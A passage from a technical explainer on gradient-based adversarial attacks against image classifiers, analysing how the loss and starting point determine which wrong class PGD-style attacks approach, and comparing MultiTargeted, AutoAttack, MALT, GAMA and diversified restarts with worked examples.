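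w · L_class + (1 − w) · Σ_i overrun_i²

In targeted runs, L_class adds up the amounts by which other classes outscore the target class, so it is practically zero once the target has the highest score. The margin loss counts only the highest-scoring rival class, and Lin and colleagues had seen runs with it in which two rivals alternated as the highest-scoring class and the target never reached the highest score.

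The weight w starts at 0.1. Whenever the image moves past a set threshold outside the ball, the attack halves w, which makes the penalty count for more. The threshold shrinks every 15 steps to force the image back. After an initial move of size ε, the attack uses Adam instead of signed steps. It still clamps the copies it tests, so every success is valid, but the clamp no longer affects the path.

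On seven CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 16/255, Constrained Gradient Descent found more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD with the same loss, L_class, in 139 of 140 sets of 10,000 attempts. The difference averaged only 0.3% to 1.3% across the experiments. Switching Auto-PGD from its best earlier loss to L_class had a larger effect at this ε, with an average gain of 0.6% to 4.5%. An untargeted version of Constrained Gradient Descent, which used a form of the margin loss, beat Auto-PGD in all 35 sets of attempts at 16/255, in 31 at 8/255 and in 28 at 4/255.

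These gains cannot be attributed to dropping projection alone, because the new attack also changes the optimiser, and Lin and colleagues tuned its starting threshold for each network, between 1.5ε and 8ε. Auto-PGD has no comparable setting to tune. The two attacks also succeeded on partly different images. On one network, the new attack succeeded on average on 199 images per 10,000 where Auto-PGD with the same loss failed, and failed on 165 where Auto-PGD succeeded.

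The penalty also doesn't affect the first direction of a run that starts inside the ball. The overrun and its gradient are zero there, so the first direction depends on L_class alone. The penalty can change the run's direction only after the run has left the ball.

A measurement from a different setting suggests that projection seldom stops an update from lowering the attack's loss. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) attacked models that keep updating their weights on the unlabelled images they receive. The attacker perturbs some images in a batch so that the model misclassifies others. Between 3.18% and 3.41% of the projected updates failed to lower the loss. Discarding those updates reduced the attack's success rate by 0.18 to 0.38 points, so they did no harm overall.

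These steps were not signed, and each update had to balance two objectives, so some of the failures may have been unrelated to projection. The figures also do not refute most of the objection by Lin and colleagues. A run can improve its loss at nearly every step and still end on a part of the boundary with no adversarial example nearby.

### Frank-Wolfe steps

The Frank-Wolfe method, which dates from 1956, stays inside the ball without projecting onto it. At each step, the attack finds the point in the ball that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear. For the ℓ∞ ball this is the corner ε · sign(g), where g is the current gradient. The attack then moves part of the way there:

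δ ← (1 − γ) · δ + γ · ε · sign(g)

The fraction γ lies between 0 and 1. The ball is convex, so it contains the line segment between any two of its points, and the new perturbation is always inside the ball.

In the example above, δ was (7, 1, −5) and the gradient signs were (+, +, −), so the corner is (8, 8, −8). With γ = 0.5, the new perturbation is (7.5, 4.5, −6.5). The clamp to the pixel range is still necessary because 253 + 4.5 is above 255, and it reduces the second change to 2.

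The size of each move depends on how far a value is from the corner. A value at +8 whose gradient turns negative drops to 0 in one step, while a PGD step of two levels takes it only to 6. A value already close to the limit in the gradient's direction barely moves. Ignoring the pixel clamp, the perturbation is a weighted average of the start and all the gradient signs. With γ = 0.5, the latest signs have a weight of one half, the ones before them a quarter, and so on. After ten steps, the first direction has a direct weight of only 0.1%, although it has influenced where the attack computed all the later gradients.

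Sriramanan and colleagues compared Frank-Wolfe steps with PGD steps, using the loss of their guided attack for both. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, ten Frank-Wolfe steps reduced the accuracy to 54.27%, and ten PGD steps reduced it to 54.95%. With five restarts, the figures were 54.00% and 54.66%. After a hundred steps, PGD was stronger, but by only 0.09 points. Across ten CIFAR-10 networks, the hundred-step results never differed by more than 0.11 points, and PGD was stronger on seven.

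Frank-Wolfe steps are therefore most useful when the attack can take only a few steps. This is usual in adversarial training, which has to attack every batch of images before the network trains on it. The ten-step comparison covers only one network, though, so its gain of about 0.7 points may not hold for others.

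## How the loss chooses the first direction

PGD maximises a loss whose only label is the true class, so the attack has no explicit target class. Its first step still moves the image closer to some wrong classes and can move it further from others. Sriramanan and colleagues argue that this can make the attack miss an adversarial example. In their illustration, an image has two wrong classes nearby, C2 and C3. The first direction leads towards C2, but the attack finds no adversarial example there. The boundary with C3 is closer, and an adversarial example of that class lies inside the ε-ball, but the attack misses it and the tester counts the image as correctly classified.

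The illustration is a schematic drawing of loss contours, so it shows that the failure is conceivable but not whether, or how often, it happens in trained networks. The mechanism follows from the formula for the loss, and it can occur even in a linear model with three classes.

### How much each wrong class counts

Croce and Hein write the gradient of the cross-entropy loss in terms of the gradients of the logits:

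∇L = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{j≠y} p_j ∇z_j

The probabilities sum to 1, so 1 − p_y is the total probability of the wrong classes. Splitting the first term among them gives

∇L = Σ_{j≠y} p_j d_j, with d_j = ∇z_j − ∇z_y

Each entry of the vector d_j is the rate at which the gap to class j closes as the corresponding pixel value rises. An attack that targeted only class j would step along sign(d_j). The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the sum of these vectors over all the wrong classes, each weighted by the model's probability for that class.

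The weights depend exponentially on the differences between logits, because p_j / p_k = exp(z_j − z_k). The cat photograph from the first section had logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for truck, so dog's weight is e², or about 7.4, times truck's. When the two classes' entries for a pixel have opposite signs, the step changes that pixel in dog's direction unless truck's entry is more than about 7.4 times as large.

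The model's confidence in the true class does not affect this balance. A higher p_y shrinks all the other probabilities by the same factor, and taking the sign of the gradient removes that factor, unless the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The balance depends only on the wrong classes' relative probabilities and their gradients.

With the margin loss, the gradient is d_j, where j is the wrong class with the highest logit, and the other wrong classes don't affect it. In the cat photograph, the first direction would be sign(d_dog), even if the truck logit rises more steeply in some other direction.

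Croce and Hein also designed a third loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly classified image, it is minus the smallest gap divided by the second smallest. Differentiating it gives a vector that points along

d_1 − (gap_1 / gap_2) · d_2

where 1 and 2 are the likeliest and second likeliest wrong classes. For the cat photograph this is d_dog − 0.5 d_truck. The attack moves towards dog and, with half the weight, away from truck. Croce and Hein wanted this bias, since it favours points where one wrong class has nearly caught up with the true class and the next is still behind. If the second likeliest class is the only reachable one, however, the bias works against the attack.

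### Likely classes and near classes

A class is reachable if some perturbation in the ball gives it a higher logit than the true class. In a linear model, d_j is the same everywhere, so the distance to each class has an exact formula. The best signed step of size r closes the gap to class j by r‖d_j‖₁, where ‖d_j‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of d_j. The smallest r that closes the whole gap is therefore

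ℓ∞ distance to class j = gap_j / ‖d_j‖₁

The class is reachable if this distance is less than ε. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) builds an attack on this ratio. The attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, without restricting the search to a fixed ball. At each step it treats the network as linear around the current point, computes the ratio for every wrong class and moves towards the class with the smallest ratio.

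The probability of a class reflects its logit gap, but not how strongly its logit responds to the pixels. A less likely class, with a larger gap, can therefore be nearer to the input than a more likely one if its logit responds much more strongly.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, prove the corresponding result for Euclidean distance. In a linear model, the shortest perturbation that changes the answer leads to the class with the lowest score

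(z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_j − ∇z_y‖₂

and the score is the length of that perturbation. (The printed lemma omits the model's constant terms and has the opposite sign in the numerator, which would rank the classes backwards.) The proof takes one step. The shortest vector that changes a linear function by a given amount points along its gradient, and its length is the amount divided by the length of the gradient. Melamed and colleagues compare the gap to a distance that the attack must cover and the norm to the speed at which it travels.

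The choice of norm can change which class is nearer. Suppose two classes both have a gap of 1, but d has a single non-zero entry of 1 for the first class and 100 non-zero entries of 0.08 for the second. The first class is nearer in Euclidean distance, at 1 compared with 1.25. In ℓ∞ distance, the second is nearer by a factor of eight, at 0.125 compared with 1, because all 100 values can change by the full amount within the ℓ∞ ball. Melamed and colleagues derive their score for Euclidean distance but test it on ℓ∞ attacks, where it is only an approximation even for a linear model.

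They also show two ImageNet photographs on which Auto-PGD failed when aimed at the most likely wrong class, but succeeded when aimed at the class with the 18th highest logit in one case and the 52nd highest in the other. They picked these photographs because AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, had failed on both. A reachable class can therefore be far down the ranking, but two photographs chosen this way don't show how common that is.

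### A three-class example

Take an image with only two pixel values and a ball of size ε = 1, so the perturbations δ₁ and δ₂ can each range from −1 to 1. The true class is A, and the logits of the two wrong classes depend only on the sum s = δ₁ + δ₂:

z_B − z_A = −1 + 0.45s

z_C − z_A = −2.5 − 1.5s

At the clean image, B is the more likely wrong class, with a probability of 25% compared with 6% for C. For B, the gap is 1 and the entries of d_B are both 0.45, so the distance is 1 / 0.9 = 1.11, just outside the ball. For C, the gap is 2.5 and the entries of d_C are both −1.5, so the distance is 2.5 / 3 = 0.83, inside the ball.

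Classes B and C contribute to the loss gradient in opposite directions. C's logit is 3.3 times as steep as B's, but B is 4.5 times as likely, so B's contribution is larger. The first direction is therefore (+, +), and the attack moves to the corner (1, 1).

| Perturbation | Gap to B | Gap to C | Cross-entropy loss | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 2.5 | 0.37 | A (right) |
| (1, 1) | 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.65 | A (right) |
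| (−1, −1) | 1.9 | −0.5 | 1.03 | C (wrong) |

At (1, 1) the loss has nearly doubled and both values are at their limits, but the model still classifies the image correctly. At the opposite corner the loss is higher and the model misclassifies the image, but a run that starts from the clean image never reaches that corner. More steps or a different step size would not help, because the gradient keeps the same sign all the way to (1, 1).

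A random start can help. The cross-entropy loss is lowest at s = −0.15. A run that starts below this value moves down to (−1, −1) and succeeds, while one that starts above it moves up and fails. If δ₁ and δ₂ are uniform between −1 and 1, the probability that s is below −t is (2 − t)² / 8, so the run succeeds with probability 42.7%. With the margin loss, the run moves towards C only if C is already the more likely wrong class. This requires s to be below −0.77, which lowers the probability of success to 18.9%. DLR has the same turning point and probability. A run targeted at C succeeds from every start, because it increases z_C − z_A alone.

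Multiplying all the logits by a constant, which leaves the model's answers unchanged, can also reverse the first direction. If the logits were half as large, B would be only 2.1 times as likely as C at the clean image, but C's logit would still be 3.3 times as steep. The first direction would then be (−, −), and the attack would succeed. Larger logits concentrate the weight on the likeliest wrong class, so the first direction under cross-entropy approaches the one under the margin loss.

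The success rates for random starts depend heavily on having only two pixel values. Suppose the same effect is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, with s equal to twice their average perturbation. The distances to B and C stay at 1.11 and 0.83, and s still runs from −2 to 2. But the random contributions now mostly cancel, so s typically starts only about 0.02 away from zero. A start below −0.15 is more than seven standard deviations below the mean and occurs less than once in a trillion runs. Even with starts at random corners, only about one run in 80,000 would succeed.

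In a linear model with many inputs, random starts change which class a run approaches only if the classes' pulls are nearly balanced or depend on very few pixels. In a real network, noise can also change the logit gradients, so restarts can help more than this calculation suggests.

The example also makes the directions towards B and C exactly opposite, which is the worst case. Every d_j contains the same term, −∇z_y, because lowering the true class's logit narrows all the gaps. A run towards B may therefore happen to reach C, but at a distance of 0.83 this requires a large overlap between d_B and d_C. If all the entries of d_C have the same size, the signs of d_B and d_C must agree on at least 92% of the pixel values for the corner that is best for B to also give C a higher logit than A.

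### When cross-entropy aims between two classes

In the example above, cross-entropy has a better chance than the margin loss because it gives C some weight. This weight can also do harm. Suppose instead that the two wrong classes are equally likely at the clean image:

z_B − z_A = −3 + 3δ₁ − δ₂

z_C − z_A = −3 − δ₁ + 3δ₂

Both classes are at a distance of 0.75 and can be reached, B at the corner (1, −1) and C at (−1, 1). But the sum of d_B = (3, −1) and d_C = (−1, 3) is (2, 2), so from the clean image, cross-entropy leads to the corner (1, 1). There, both gaps are still 1 and the model still classifies the image correctly.

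With the margin loss, the run goes to the corner of whichever class is ahead at the start and succeeds, except in an exact tie. With cross-entropy, the start has to give one class a clear enough lead, so a uniform start succeeds 74.4% of the time. The margin loss fails when it ignores a near class that is not the most likely, while a cross-entropy run can also end at a compromise between several near classes.

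### Convex losses and concave losses

Sriramanan and colleagues attribute the failure to "the non-convex nature of the loss function", but PGD also fails in both examples above, where the loss is convex.

A convex function is shaped like a bowl, and the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. It is easy to minimise because every way down leads to the lowest level. It is harder to maximise because the highest points are on the rim, which can be higher on one side than on the other, so the result of an uphill search depends on where it starts. In general, an uphill search can be relied on to reach the highest level only on a concave function, which is shaped like a dome and has no lower peaks where the search could stop.

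For a linear model, both of PGD's usual losses are convex, because cross-entropy is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions and the margin loss is the largest of several linear functions. Gowal and colleagues use this fact to prove that PGD's success on such a model depends only on the starting point. The difficulty is therefore more accurately called "non-concave", a term Sriramanan and colleagues use in the caption of a different figure.

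In a linear model with only two classes, one signed step of size ε from the clean image finds the worst perturbation. This failure therefore needs at least two wrong classes that lie in different directions from the image.

A linear model limits how many false peaks the margin loss can have. At any peak, no small change increases the difference between the leading wrong class's logit and the true class's. Because that difference is linear, no larger change inside the ball increases it either, so the peak is already the best point for that class. Apart from ties, a model with ten classes can therefore have at most nine separate peaks, one for each wrong class. This is why separate targeted runs work so well in linear models. Cross-entropy can have additional peaks at compromises such as (1, 1) in the second example.

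Gowal and colleagues also simulated how often the starting point causes failure. They drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes and one input value, and ran PGD from two random starts. The attack succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that had an adversarial example. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but the rate fell to 92.39% when only one was. In simulations with more classes, PGD also did worse as the number of reachable classes fell. The researchers regard few reachable classes as a mark of a good classifier, so the failure may be more common on the models that testers most want to measure. The percentages do not carry over to images, because with a single input value a random start can land almost anywhere in the ball.

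### What a curved network adds

In a real network, d_j changes from point to point, so the distance formula gives only an estimate. A class that looks unreachable from the start can be within reach if its logit rises more steeply further on, and a class that looks near can be farther away than it looks if its logit levels off. The difference between one wrong logit and the true one can also have several peaks inside the ball, so a run can stop at the wrong peak even when it targets the right class or when there is only one wrong class.

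Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets, the fast gradient sign method left some images correctly classified even with a very large ε. In a linear model with no limits on pixel values, the loss along the first direction rises at least as fast as it does at the start, so it must eventually pass log C, above which the prediction is always wrong. If the method fails however large ε is, either the network is nonlinear or the limits on pixel values have cut the step short.

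The linear picture therefore applies only to the extent that the gradients stay similar inside the ball. Melamed and colleagues measured this on one robust network for CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and one for ImageNet. They moved from each test image to the edge of the ball in 100 small steps and compared the gradient along the way with the gradient at the start. The gradient changed very little along random directions, but the total change was larger along the gradient itself because small deviations built up. They also plotted the logits along the path to an adversarial example next to a linear prediction from the clean image, and the two looked much alike.

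They also prove that two-layer networks are almost linear in certain directions if the training images lie in a flat, low-dimensional part of the input space. The proof requires a smooth activation function whose slope never gets close to zero, so it doesn't cover ReLU, the most common activation function.

Gowal and colleagues used a different measure. They collected the gradients of the logits at 100 random points in the ball and checked whether these mostly lay along a few common directions, as they would in a nearly linear network. The gradients did so in three robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks, but not in the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues. In that case, Gowal and colleagues recommend using more random starts with a single loss rather than separate runs for each class.

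The linear explanation is more convincing for robust photograph classifiers than for digit classifiers. Even for photographs, it may be weakest on the images that are hard to attack. The logits of the photograph whose reachable class had only the 52nd highest logit looked less linear than those of ordinary images. Melamed and colleagues suspect that networks are less linear around such images in general, but leave the question open.

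### Why later steps seldom turn back

In a linear model, recomputing the gradient at every step reinforces a bad first direction, although in principle it could correct one. Moving towards B raises B's probability and lowers C's, which gives B even more weight in the next gradient. In the first three-class example, B's pull is 1.3 times as strong as C's at the clean image, 3.6 times as strong after one step of ε/4, and 66 times as strong at the corner (1, 1).

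This holds for any convex loss, because the slope of a convex function along a straight line never decreases. If the loss rises at the start of a step, it rises at least as steeply at the end, so reversing the step would lower it. Auto-PGD also gets stuck. Its first step of 2ε takes it from the clean image to (1, 1), and when it later halves the step size, it returns to the point with the highest loss so far, which is the same corner.

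In a curved network, the gradient can turn during a run, so the attack can switch to a different wrong class. It may not switch, because the loss may have a peak on the way towards the first one. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) proves that projected gradient ascent very probably gets close to a peak of the loss. The proof covers wide two-layer networks with random weights, a squared-error loss and a small Euclidean ball. It places the peak on the surface of the ball and rules out runs that stall in the interior, but the peak need not be the highest one. These networks have only one output, so the proof does not cover competition between wrong classes.

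The direct evidence on trained networks comes from *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022), which compares Auto-PGD with an attack that combines gradients from successive steps differently. Auto-PGD rarely switched the class it was attacking during a run, while the other attack switched often and succeeded on some images by reaching a class other than the one Auto-PGD had attacked. A follow-up, *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024), found that larger moves between successive points gave more varied classes and a stronger attack.

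Rare switching is not a fault in itself, because a run towards a reachable class does not need to switch. The images on which a different class led to success are stronger evidence, because Auto-PGD stayed with one class while another was within reach. But the two attacks also take different paths through the ball, so some of these successes may come from a better search rather than the change of class.

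## Attacks that change the first direction

A run that starts towards an unreachable class seldom turns towards a different one, so most remedies change how the run begins. The computation each one needs is easiest to count in gradient evaluations, each of which takes a forward pass to compute the logits and a backward pass to compute the gradient. An ordinary 100-step PGD run needs 100 evaluations per image.

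### Restarts

Suppose that each run on a given image succeeds with probability p. Every restart draws its noise independently, so k runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one run succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 50%, two runs are enough 75% of the time and ten runs 99.9% of the time. When p is close to zero, the formula is roughly kp, so each new run adds only about p to the chance of success. In the three-class example spread over 3,072 pixel values, p was about 1 in 80,000 with corner starts. At that rate, a thousand runs succeed only 1.2% of the time, and a 50% chance of success takes about 55,000 runs, or 5.5 million gradient evaluations for a single image.

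A test set contains images with very different values of p, which makes the stall hard to recognise. Suppose 100 images all have an adversarial example in the ball, and p is 50% for half of them and 1 in 80,000 for the rest. Ten runs fool nearly all of the first half. The next ninety runs fool only about 0.1 more images on average. The count levels off, although half of the images still have an adversarial example that the attack has not found. Gowal and colleagues saw such a plateau on CIFAR-10 networks and took it as a sign that p is low for some images.

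Failed runs set an upper limit on p. If 20 runs all fail, p is below 14% with 95% confidence, and if 100 all fail, it is below 3%. But a tester is unlikely to do enough runs to rule out a p of 1 in 80,000.

### One run for each wrong class

The MultiTargeted attack of Gowal and colleagues goes through the wrong classes one at a time. For each target class t, it starts at a random point in the ball and takes K steps of PGD on the surrogate loss

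z_t − z_y

The attack then moves on to the next class. It succeeds if the model misclassifies the input at any step, even as a class other than the target t. The first direction is sign(d_t), so no more likely class can outweigh the target.

Gowal and colleagues prove that if the model is linear throughout the set of allowed inputs and this set is convex, MultiTargeted finds the best attack within C − 1 runs, where C is the number of classes. The proof depends on swapping two maxima:

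max over x′ of [ max over t of (z_t − z_y) ] = max over t of [ max over x′ of (z_t − z_y) ]

Here x′ ranges over the allowed inputs and t over the wrong classes. The left side is the highest margin loss in the ball. On the right, each inner problem maximises a linear function over a convex set. Every local maximum of such a problem is global, so a run long enough to cross the ball reaches the maximum from any starting point. The largest of the C − 1 results is then the highest margin loss. If it is negative, the ball contains no adversarial example, and the failed attack proves robustness within the ball. The argument also covers models whose logit differences are strictly monotonic.

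The theorem's wording includes cross-entropy, but for that loss it holds only for whether misclassification occurs. Suppose one allowed input puts a single wrong class's logit 1 above the true class's and the rest far below, while another puts two wrong classes' logits 0.9 above it. The first input has a higher margin loss but a lower cross-entropy than the second. A targeted run moves toward the first. Both inputs are adversarial examples, so the test result is the same.

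The guarantee fails if the set of allowed inputs is not convex, even for a linear model. The counterexample has two input values, three classes and an irregular set whose worst point lies in one corner. Gowal and colleagues show that the margin loss reaches that corner from a larger region of starting points than MultiTargeted does, but that MultiTargeted has the larger region after a slight shift of the clean input. In a non-convex set, a run can stop at a local maximum because moving further uphill would take it through points outside the set. A margin-loss run may avoid this by heading for one class first and turning towards another when that class's score becomes higher.

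The ε-ball is convex, so the counterexample mainly illustrates what can happen with nonlinear networks, which can map the ball to a non-convex set of outputs. A convex set of outputs is not enough for the linear analysis to apply, although Gowal and colleagues suggest that it is. For example, with one pixel and two classes, the true class's logit could stay fixed while the other logit rises and falls twice across the ball. The possible outputs then form a line segment, which is convex, but a targeted run can still stop at the lower peak.

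With 100 steps per run, MultiTargeted needs 900 gradient evaluations for ten classes and 99,900 for ImageNet's thousand classes. Targeting only the T classes with the highest logits is faster, but the guarantee no longer holds because the reachable class may not be among them.

On a curved network, ordinary restarts can work better than the same number of targeted runs. Suppose that only one of nine wrong classes is reachable and that a run targeted at it succeeds half the time. MultiTargeted runs once per class, so it succeeds with probability 50%. Nine ordinary runs do better if each has more than a 7.4% chance of success. Gowal and colleagues also describe a combined attack that adds one margin-loss run to every cycle of targeted runs, which takes about 11% more computation with ten classes.

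### AutoAttack and its nine targets

AutoAttack, the combination of four attacks by Croce and Hein, limits the number of targets to nine whatever the number of classes. It has no settings for the user to tune. Its parts are:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. This is a single untargeted run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted version of the DLR loss, with one run of 100 steps for each of the nine likeliest wrong classes.
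- A targeted version of FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack. FAB treats the network as linear around the current point, steps towards the boundary with the target class and keeps a bias towards the clean image, because it looks for the smallest perturbation that works. It also makes nine runs of 100 steps.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's output scores. It makes up to 5,000 queries and has no gradient that could point the wrong way.

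The targeted DLR loss does not aim purely at its target. Number the wrong classes from the likeliest down, as before. For a correctly classified image, the loss is minus gap_t divided by the average of gap_2 and gap_3, and its gradient points along

d_t − r · (d_2 + d_3) / 2, with r = gap_t / average of gap_2 and gap_3

If gap_t is 6 and the average is 3, r is 2, and the attack puts twice as much weight on moving away from the second and third most likely classes as on moving towards the target. The attack can even increase the loss by making the model more confident. If the true class's logit rises by 1 and the others stay the same, the loss rises from −6/3 = −2 to −7/4 = −1.75. In a linear model this need not stop the run, because a ratio of two linear functions has no local maxima that aren't global as long as the ranking of the classes and the sign of the denominator stay the same. But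 for a target far down the ranking, the first step may not bring the image closer to the target's boundary.

### Choosing targets by distance

MALT, an attack by Melamed and colleagues, keeps the nine targeted Auto-PGD runs but chooses the targets differently. It takes the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and computes the gradient of each logit at the clean image. It then estimates the distance to each class by dividing the class's gap by the Euclidean length of d_j. It attacks the nine classes with the smallest estimates, stopping at the first success.

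Melamed and colleagues count the passes through the network for an image that withstands every run:

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | 1,827 | 900 | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| AutoAttack, all four parts | 7,827 | 1,900 | 9,727 |
| MALT | 900 | 1,000 | 1,900 |

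FAB uses two forward passes per step and three more per target, for a total of 1,827. MALT uses 100 backward passes for its ranking and 1,800 passes for its nine runs.

By this count, AutoAttack uses 5.1 times as many passes as MALT, mostly because MALT drops FAB and Square Attack, which account for nearly four fifths of AutoAttack's passes. The ranking adds 100 passes to the 1,800 that nine targeted runs would need without it. This count weights forward and backward passes equally. If a backward pass took twice as long as a forward pass, the ratio of computing time would be 4.0. The ratio is 1.9 for backward passes alone, which is the number of gradients each attack computes.

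MALT ranks the classes only once, at the clean image, while DeepFool and untargeted FAB choose the nearest class again at every step. If the logits are nonlinear inside the ball, MALT's ranking can give all nine runs poor targets. The ranking also uses Euclidean distance, which can order classes differently from the ℓ∞ distance used in most tests. On ImageNet, MALT never considers the 899 wrong classes with the lowest logits, however steep those logits are. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so MALT attacks all of them and the ranking affects only the order.

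### Rewarding any change in the output

Sriramanan and colleagues object that attacking classes one by one becomes too expensive as the number of classes grows. Their Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA) tries to find a better direction within a single untargeted run. Its loss is

L = max_{j≠y} p_j − p_y + λ Σ_j (p_j − p_j⁰)²

The first two terms are the margin loss, computed on probabilities instead of logits. The sum measures how far the output probabilities have moved from p⁰, the probabilities at a reference point. The weight λ starts at 50 and falls by 2 after every step, reaching zero after 25 steps. The remaining 75 steps of a 100-step run maximise only the probability margin.

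Even without the added term, the probability margin gives a different first direction from the logit margin. If class 1 is the likeliest wrong class, the gradient works out as

∇(p_1 − p_y) = p_1 d_1 + (p_y − p_1) Σ_{j≠y} p_j d_j

The sum on the right is the cross-entropy gradient, so the probability margin combines the two usual losses. For the cat photograph, cross-entropy gives dog about 7 times the weight of truck, the probability margin gives it about 17 times, and the logit margin gives truck no weight.

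The gradient of the added term is

2λ Σ_j (p_j − p_j⁰) ∇p_j

The term weights each class in proportion to how far its probability has already moved. With λ at 50, a class that has gained two percentage points gets a weight of 2, compared with the weight of 1 that the margin gives the leading wrong class. A class that has lost two points gets a weight of −2, so the attack pushes its probability down further. The term therefore reinforces changes that have already begun. Sriramanan and colleagues compare this to momentum and expect it to make the run less sensitive to erratic local gradients.

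At the reference point, all the differences are zero and so is the gradient of the term, so the term can affect the first direction only if the run starts somewhere else. The paper defines the reference point in two ways. In Equation 1 it is the clean image, and because the starting noise has already changed the probabilities a little, the term acts from the first step. In Algorithm 1 it is the noised image from which the run starts, so the term has no effect until the second step.

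A reviewer of the paper by Sriramanan and colleagues noticed that the added term is zero at the first step of a run that starts from the clean image. The reviewer also thought that the submitted code minimised the term, contrary to the text. In their reply, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published with the paper, Sriramanan and colleagues corrected a sign error in the margin part of Equation 1 and explained that the attack maximises the added term while the related training method minimises it. They did not discuss the reference point. The front page of the released code, val-iisc's *GAMA-GAT*, describes the attack as guided by the network's output for the clean image. This matches Equation 1, but the description is only one sentence long and does not show which image the program uses.

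The difference can decide whether a run succeeds. In the three-class example over 3,072 pixel values, the probability margin leads towards the unreachable class B from practically every random corner. Under Algorithm 1, the first step of 2ε takes the image to the best corner for B, and the added term then reinforces B. Under Equation 1, the noise sometimes raises the probability of the reachable class C enough for the added term to outweigh the margin, and the first step goes towards C. This happens in about 5% of runs, compared with 1 in 80,000 for cross-entropy, so twenty runs would have a 64% chance of at least one success.

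The training method must use the clean image as its reference. It adds noise and then takes a single step, so comparing with the noised image would make the term useless. The printed training algorithm uses the clean image.

Sriramanan and colleagues justify the term by analogy with graduated optimisation, which starts with a smoother version of a difficult function and gradually restores the original. They add in their reply to the reviewers that the outputs of robust networks change slowly, so maximising the change should lead towards the least smooth direction nearby. Neither argument connects the term to distance. A class's probability can change a lot without the class becoming reachable, as with B in the example. If a class's logit is steep but very low, its probability hardly changes at first, so the term does little to steer the attack towards that class. Several reviewers asked for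 a better theoretical account, and one asked whether the paper's drawing of the failure matches what happens in practice.

GAMA uses one gradient evaluation per step, like ordinary PGD, plus a forward pass for the reference probabilities. A targeted version replaces the margin with a separate run for each of the five most likely wrong classes, which takes 500 evaluations at 100 steps per run.

### Random directions in the output

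Uniform noise over thousands of pixels hardly changes the logits. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, therefore choose the random direction in the output. Before each run, their method draws a weight w_j between −1 and 1 for every class, including the true one. It then takes two signed steps that increase the weighted sum of the logits, and projects back into the ball after each:

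x ← Proj( x + η · sign(∇ₓ Σ_j w_j z_j) )

The usual attack, with its usual loss, starts from the resulting point. Every restart draws new weights.

On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the outputs at different starting points was 6.41 with this method and 0.38 with uniform noise. Adding two steps of PGD after uniform noise increased the distance only to 0.43, so the variety comes from the random weights, not the additional steps.

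In the three-class example, output-diversified starts avoid the stall. A set of weights and its negative are equally likely, so the two steps go towards C half the time, however many pixels there are. If each step is ε/4, they move the image far enough towards C for PGD to continue there with either cross-entropy or the margin loss. Each run has a 50% chance of success, so the chance that ten runs all fail is less than one in a thousand.

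Diversification takes two gradient evaluations per restart. Tashiro and colleagues compensate by shortening the main run by two steps, so a 20-step restart has 2 steps of diversification and 18 of PGD.

The method becomes less precise as the number of classes grows. If all the logit gradients have the same length and unrelated directions, a class with the full weight of 1 contributes a vector about half as long as the total with ten classes, but only about 1/18 as long with a thousand, so a restart seldom clearly favours one class. The two steps also change only where the main run starts. If they don't move the image far enough for the loss gradient to point towards the reachable class, the main run moves back towards the more likely one.

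Tashiro and colleagues saw the smallest gain on a handwritten-digit network and suggest that networks with fewer non-linear transformations benefit less. Non-linearity cannot fully explain the benefit, because the three-class example is linear and benefits greatly. The digit networks of Mądry and colleagues also have few layers but are not close to linear inside the ball, as Gowal and colleagues found for one of them. So the number of layers does not reliably predict how well random starts work.

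### Changing the loss during a run

More recent attacks use more than one loss. MOS-Attack (2025) optimises multiple losses at the same time. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) uses two losses one after the other.

Auto-PGD computes a gradient at the starting point before its main loop. Variant A, the simplest version of the method, uses cross-entropy for this initial gradient and the untargeted DLR loss for all later ones. This changes little besides the first direction. DLR initially moves away from the second most likely wrong class, while cross-entropy gives every wrong class some positive weight. Because Auto-PGD's first step is as wide as the ball, one cross-entropy gradient is enough to put the DLR run in a different corner.

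Variant A+ adds a few steps before the DLR phase. At each one, it finds the class with the tenth highest logit for every image and maximises the negative of the targeted DLR loss for that class, which pushes the image away from it. With ten classes, this is the least likely class of all. Moving away from a class that is no threat seems pointless, but the formula for the targeted loss suggests a reason. With the sign reversed, the gradient points along

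−d_t + r · (d_2 + d_3) / 2

The gap to the tenth class is larger than the average gap to the second and third most likely wrong classes, so r is above 1. The attack puts more weight on moving towards those two classes than on moving away from the tenth, whereas ordinary DLR moves away from one of the two.

The attack ends these steps based on the share of images in a batch whose tenth-ranked class has not changed since the previous step. It switches to ordinary DLR at the first unusually large jump in this share, then switches after the same number of steps in all later batches. The timing of the switch therefore depends on which images are in the first batch. Al-Najjar and Jelasity leave open whether the tenth class is the best choice.

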